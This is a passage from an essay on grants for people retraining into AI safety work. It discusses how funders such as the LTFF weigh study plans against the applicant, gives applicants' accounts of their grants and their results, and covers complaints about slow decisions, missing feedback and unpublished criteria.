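One reply is that the plan is also evidence about the person. An applicant who has chosen sensible material, estimated how long it will take and noticed what might go wrong has shown some of the judgement that independent study requires. Bergal's practice supports this, because she put a lot of weight on the proposal even when she was mainly betting on the person.

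This largely reconciles the two views for applicants the evaluator doesn't know. Zhu had lived with Lynn, and Larsen had references and a public post, so neither case rested on the application alone. For a stranger with no referee, a careful plan may be the best available substitute for a conversation. It can also point to better evidence, such as code or notes from the applicant's earlier study.

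The two views still conflict in some cases. A good plan partly reflects how well the applicant already knows the field, which depends on whom they have met and how much free time they have had. A talented physicist who discovered AI safety last month may write a worse study plan than a mediocre applicant who has attended reading groups for two years. On Bergal's argument, the physicist could easily be the better person to fund, but an evaluator with three hours per application might not discover this.

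People testing their fit may also be unable to say honestly what they will be doing in month five, but they can still be specific about the test. The physicist could propose to spend four weeks on interpretability exercises and four on AI governance, show the results to someone in each area, and go back to physics if neither goes well. An evaluator would learn something about the physicist's judgement from this plan, even though the physicist hasn't yet chosen a career.

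## What applicants report and what is known about results

Few applicants for study grants have published an account of applying, and most of those who have were funded. The fullest account is by Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer who received $79,120 from the LTFF in June 2022.

### Bailey's plan and what became of it

When Bailey applied, he had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including a year and a half at Amazon. He had little background in mathematics, and his only machine learning training was half of an online course. He wanted to become a research engineer at an alignment organisation, a job that mostly involves building and running experiments.

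In *Reflections on my 5 month alignment upskilling grant*, Bailey says he asked AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, to help him write a study plan. He then asked people at labs where he hoped to work to improve it. On their advice, he cut a lot of unnecessary preparation. He had assumed he needed a full linear algebra course before using PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, but he ended up learning the mathematics alongside the programming. He later found out that his plan was more detailed than it had to be. He still thought the detail was good, and regretted only the time he spent polishing it.

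He planned about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, with weeks ranging from 15 to 30. In five months he completed a first course in linear algebra, some probability, and (poorly, he says) single-variable calculus and half of multivariable calculus. He also reproduced several reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a program by trial and reward, and completed about three-quarters of a machine-learning bootcamp's curriculum. His written explanation of one algorithm became teaching material for another course.

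The grant also paid for tutors in mathematics, reinforcement learning and the bootcamp material. Bailey found that they sped up his learning quite a bit, and he recommends tutoring to other well-paid professionals because it costs little compared with replacing their salary. In the September 2023 session that Zhang hosted, a fund manager said mentors are valuable for junior people who want to do independent research in AI governance, because those who have mentors are less likely to lose direction or become depressed.

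Bailey had meant to go deeper into reinforcement learning after the first couple of months, but by then he could see that he needed to learn about transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. His plan had reserved significant time for a subfield he hadn't yet chosen, so he could switch without abandoning the plan. He built a transformer from scratch and joined the early part of MATS. By five months into the grant, MATS had invited him to its full-time research programme in Berkeley for two months. He thinks he probably wouldn't have got in without the switch.

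Bailey's experience supports both planning and flexibility, which conflict less than they seem to. He specified what he already knew he needed and told the fund he would choose some of the rest later. It is unclear whether the managers liked his leaving some choices open or merely tolerated it. Bailey heard only that he had been successful, and couldn't tell whether he had been an obvious or a borderline choice. BlueDot now tells applicants for its Career Transition Grants that "We expect plans to change", though it still asks for milestones.

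The following year went less smoothly, as Bailey recounts in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. His goal had been to get into MATS, not to do any particular research there, so he had applied to a wide variety of mentors. Two accepted him. One worked on evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, but Bailey doubted that governments or labs would act on the results. He chose the other, who worked on aligning language models. The projects weren't ready when he arrived, and he spent part of his time trying to improve his math when he could have been using his engineering skills. He felt he didn't get much done.

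Bailey then turned to interpretability. He had already accepted funding for a six-month project with Joseph Bloom when he discovered during a two-week research sprint that the work didn't suit him. He struggled until the two arranged for Bailey to take on engineering tasks that Bloom had been putting off, which sped up Bloom's research.

Meanwhile, governments and labs had begun to take evaluations seriously. Towards the end of 2023 Bailey applied for jobs in that area, and the UK government's AI task force, now the AI Security Institute, hired him. No one writing a study plan in mid-2022 could have predicted this route. His applications drew on his background in software engineering and on the experience with language models he had begun to gain when he changed his plan.

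### Two applications on Manifund

Manifund is a website where people publish funding proposals and donors choose which to support, so unsuccessful proposals can remain visible. In 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, used it to ask for $32,000 to work on AI safety four days a week for three months.

Peters's application on Manifund, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, proposed research on measuring dangerous capabilities in AI models. It budgeted $30,000 for a stipend and $2,000 for access to models, listed things that might go wrong, and gave returning to software engineering as a fallback. He labelled his goals "examples, not commitments" and said he would change direction if something more useful came up.

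Joel Becker, who had invited the application, funded it in full. Becker worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Peters had been building on METR's research in his spare time. For lack of money, Peters was spending only about a day and a half a week on it. Becker's main reason for funding him was that his colleagues were more excited about Peters's work than about that of anyone else building on their research independently. Peters's plan probably mattered much less to the decision than this earlier work.

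Peters didn't follow the plan closely either. On his website, he lists the draft research proposal behind the application as scrapped, and one direction he explored early in the grant didn't lead to a finished product. But together with another Manifund grant, the money led to a new non-profit, Lyptus Research, and a published study with ten professional participants. The work took longer than planned, and a later grant covered the shortfall.

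In *Advancing AI Safety*, Nguyen asked for about $20,700 to move into AI safety full-time and raised nothing. The undated proposal named two courses and a structured training programme, divided the budget into four parts, and listed measures of success, including a technical portfolio and a job in AI safety. Nguyen had learned programming independently, worked as a support engineer at the software company SAP, and founded a non-profit startup.

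This proposal was specific about the study material but not about the results. It didn't say how many months the money would cover, or which projects Nguyen would build and by when. It also didn't describe any earlier AI safety project that a donor could inspect. These omissions might have put donors off, but nobody left a comment, and some donors may never have seen the page. Failing to attract a donor also differs from being rejected by a fund that has evaluated the application. No rejected LTFF applicant appears to have published a full application for study money, so Nguyen's proposal is the closest available example.

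### Evidence that newcomers find hard to produce

In May 2023, a software engineer who hoped to work on alignment complained that funders and employers wanted legible evidence of ability. The engineer worried that following the usual advice to publish ideas online would be irresponsible, because good ideas about alignment could also help companies build more powerful AI. They thought technical exercises would take time that might be better spent on research, and that public reading notes mostly demonstrated conscientiousness. They also felt that their best abilities, such as learning quickly and generating ideas, were hard to measure.

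The engineer had not yet applied to the LTFF. One of its guest managers replied that the fund was often excited about funding people for around six months to try alignment research, and could keep supporting those who did well. The engineer may therefore have overestimated how much evidence they needed, although another commenter expected the funding bar to be higher than before.

A newcomer can write a careful study plan or reproduce a published experiment. Reproducing an experiment takes time, but it shows technical skill without revealing a new idea. Neither the plan nor the reproduction is good evidence of originality, so an applicant whose main strength is having ideas may still need a referee who knows them or a conversation with the evaluator.

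### Waits and missing feedback

In September 2023 Zhang estimated that the median wait for LTFF applicants was about a month and the average about two months, and called this "obviously very bad". The gap between the two figures implies that some people waited much longer. One critic pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and had heard that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after that deadline to learn the status of their applications.

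Some applicants were waiting because the fund had put their applications on hold while it raised money. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one person who had applied at the end of April said they had received neither a rejection nor a notice of the delay. The person running AI Safety Support, which had helped Bailey, waited so long that the organisation ran out of money and they gave up. They then learned that the fund was also short of money, and that it would already have rejected the application if it had been below the normal bar. They thought knowing this could have been critical, because they had recently been talking to someone who could have funded the organisation personally.

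Parikh agreed that the LTFF was slower than he would like, but thought some of the criticism was unfair. The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, it relied mostly on part-time managers, and he had heard similar complaints about other funders in the field. Someone with experience of traditional charity fundraising guessed that 80% of foundations take longer than two months, and that the average is about three to six months. Another commenter attributed the delays to a roughly fivefold increase in grant volume over the previous year or two.

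These are reasonable defences of the fund's speed, but they don't excuse an inaccurate promise. Both Parikh and Zhang agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations. Someone deciding when to leave a job can plan around a three-month wait if they know about it. Applicants can also protect their study plans from delays by scheduling work relative to the grant's start instead of giving calendar dates. As of late 2026, BlueDot says it decides on Career Transition Grants in about two weeks, and it may ask promising applicants a follow-up question first.

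Applicants also often complained about the lack of feedback. Zhang acknowledged that the LTFF rarely gave any to rejected applicants and gave only a little to successful ones. A standard rejection letter from March 2024 attributed this to the high volume of applications. People could reapply if their applications had become substantially more competitive, but without feedback they might not know whether to improve the plan, gain more experience or choose another research area. One fund manager advised rejected applicants to remember that these decisions are noisy and often wrong, and to continue with a project that still excited them in their own time or with money from elsewhere.

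### Criteria that funders don't write down

In June 2025 the head of an advocacy group that the LTFF had rejected criticised AI safety funders for evaluating applications informally. The critic had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored applications against published criteria with a set number of points for each. The critic wanted funders to do the same, and to explain in writing whenever they overruled the scores. The LTFF's scale from −5 to +5 was a step in this direction, but the critic objected that it only turned a manager's subjective judgement into a number.

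One LTFF manager replied that no functional fund had formal criteria. The manager's own principles were spread across many online comments, and the fund deliberately included people with different views. The critic gave examples of foundations that publish scoring criteria, which seems to disprove the manager's claim, though a fund could still have good reasons to want varied judgements.

Another grantmaker worried that applicants would pursue whatever the criteria measured. If a funder counted an advocacy group's meetings with congressional staff, for example, the group might arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic thought a funder could prevent this by also scoring the quality of the meetings, and that a five-page set of criteria for a million-dollar grant would usually not be worth gaming.

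This answer is less convincing for study grants. If applications earned points for naming a textbook, weekly hours and milestones, nearly all of them would soon do so. Completed work would be better to score, although AI coding tools have made that easier to produce too, so an evaluator may need to ask the applicant about it. Zhang recognised in 2023 that the LTFF's openness about its decisions probably made gaming easier, but described this as a deliberate trade-off.

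Another proposal would require less work from funders, who could record simple scores for the reasons each application did well or badly, then publish statistics. They could perhaps also let applicants request some of their own scores by automated email. The person who suggested this accepted that applicants might game the scores, but thought they would improve their projects if the scores measured the right things. Such statistics could show how often funders reject study requests for being too vague, but no AI safety funder appears to have published them.

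### What is known about results

In 2023 someone asked the LTFF what fraction of its upskilling grantees were doing impactful work several years later. Parikh replied that the fund had no public data, but that informal internal checks suggested the grants often helped people get into impactful work, sometimes outside the area they had studied. The fund was also conducting evaluations that would look at upskilling grants in particular, and was trying to involve outside groups to reduce bias. Parikh hoped to share more concrete data within a few months.

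No such evaluation appears to have come out before the fund announced its closure. The informal checks may have been right, but Parikh didn't say how many grants they covered or what counted as success. BlueDot asks its grantees for a final report and may follow up later to improve its funding decisions. If BlueDot publishes what it learns, this could eventually provide better evidence.

For now, funders mostly publish examples they have chosen. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, for example, includes Neuronpedia, which began as a game and became interpretability infrastructure used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also presents selected past recipients, such as Cai. Bailey writes more candidly about his mistakes, but he too had received a grant and found a job in the field.

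Like the LTFF's grant list, these stories leave out rejected applications, so they can't show whether specificity helped people get funded. Suppose a hypothetical fund accepts 200 of 1,000 applications, and 150 of the accepted ones have detailed plans. The acceptance rates for detailed and less detailed applications depend on how many of the rejected ones were also detailed. If 600 of the 800 were, the acceptance rate was 20% with or without a detailed plan. If only 200 were, the rate was 43% with a detailed plan and 8% without one.

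Even a large difference in acceptance rates between detailed and vague applications wouldn't prove that detail was the cause, because applicants who know the field well tend to have better track records as well as better plans. A fund could test this by randomly choosing whether evaluators saw a brief or a detailed version of each plan, but nobody seems to have tried it.

It is unclear whether a detailed plan makes the study itself more productive. Bailey and Peters both changed their plans and ended up working in AI safety, but nobody knows how they would have done with vaguer plans. People who made little progress on a grant are also less likely to write about it.
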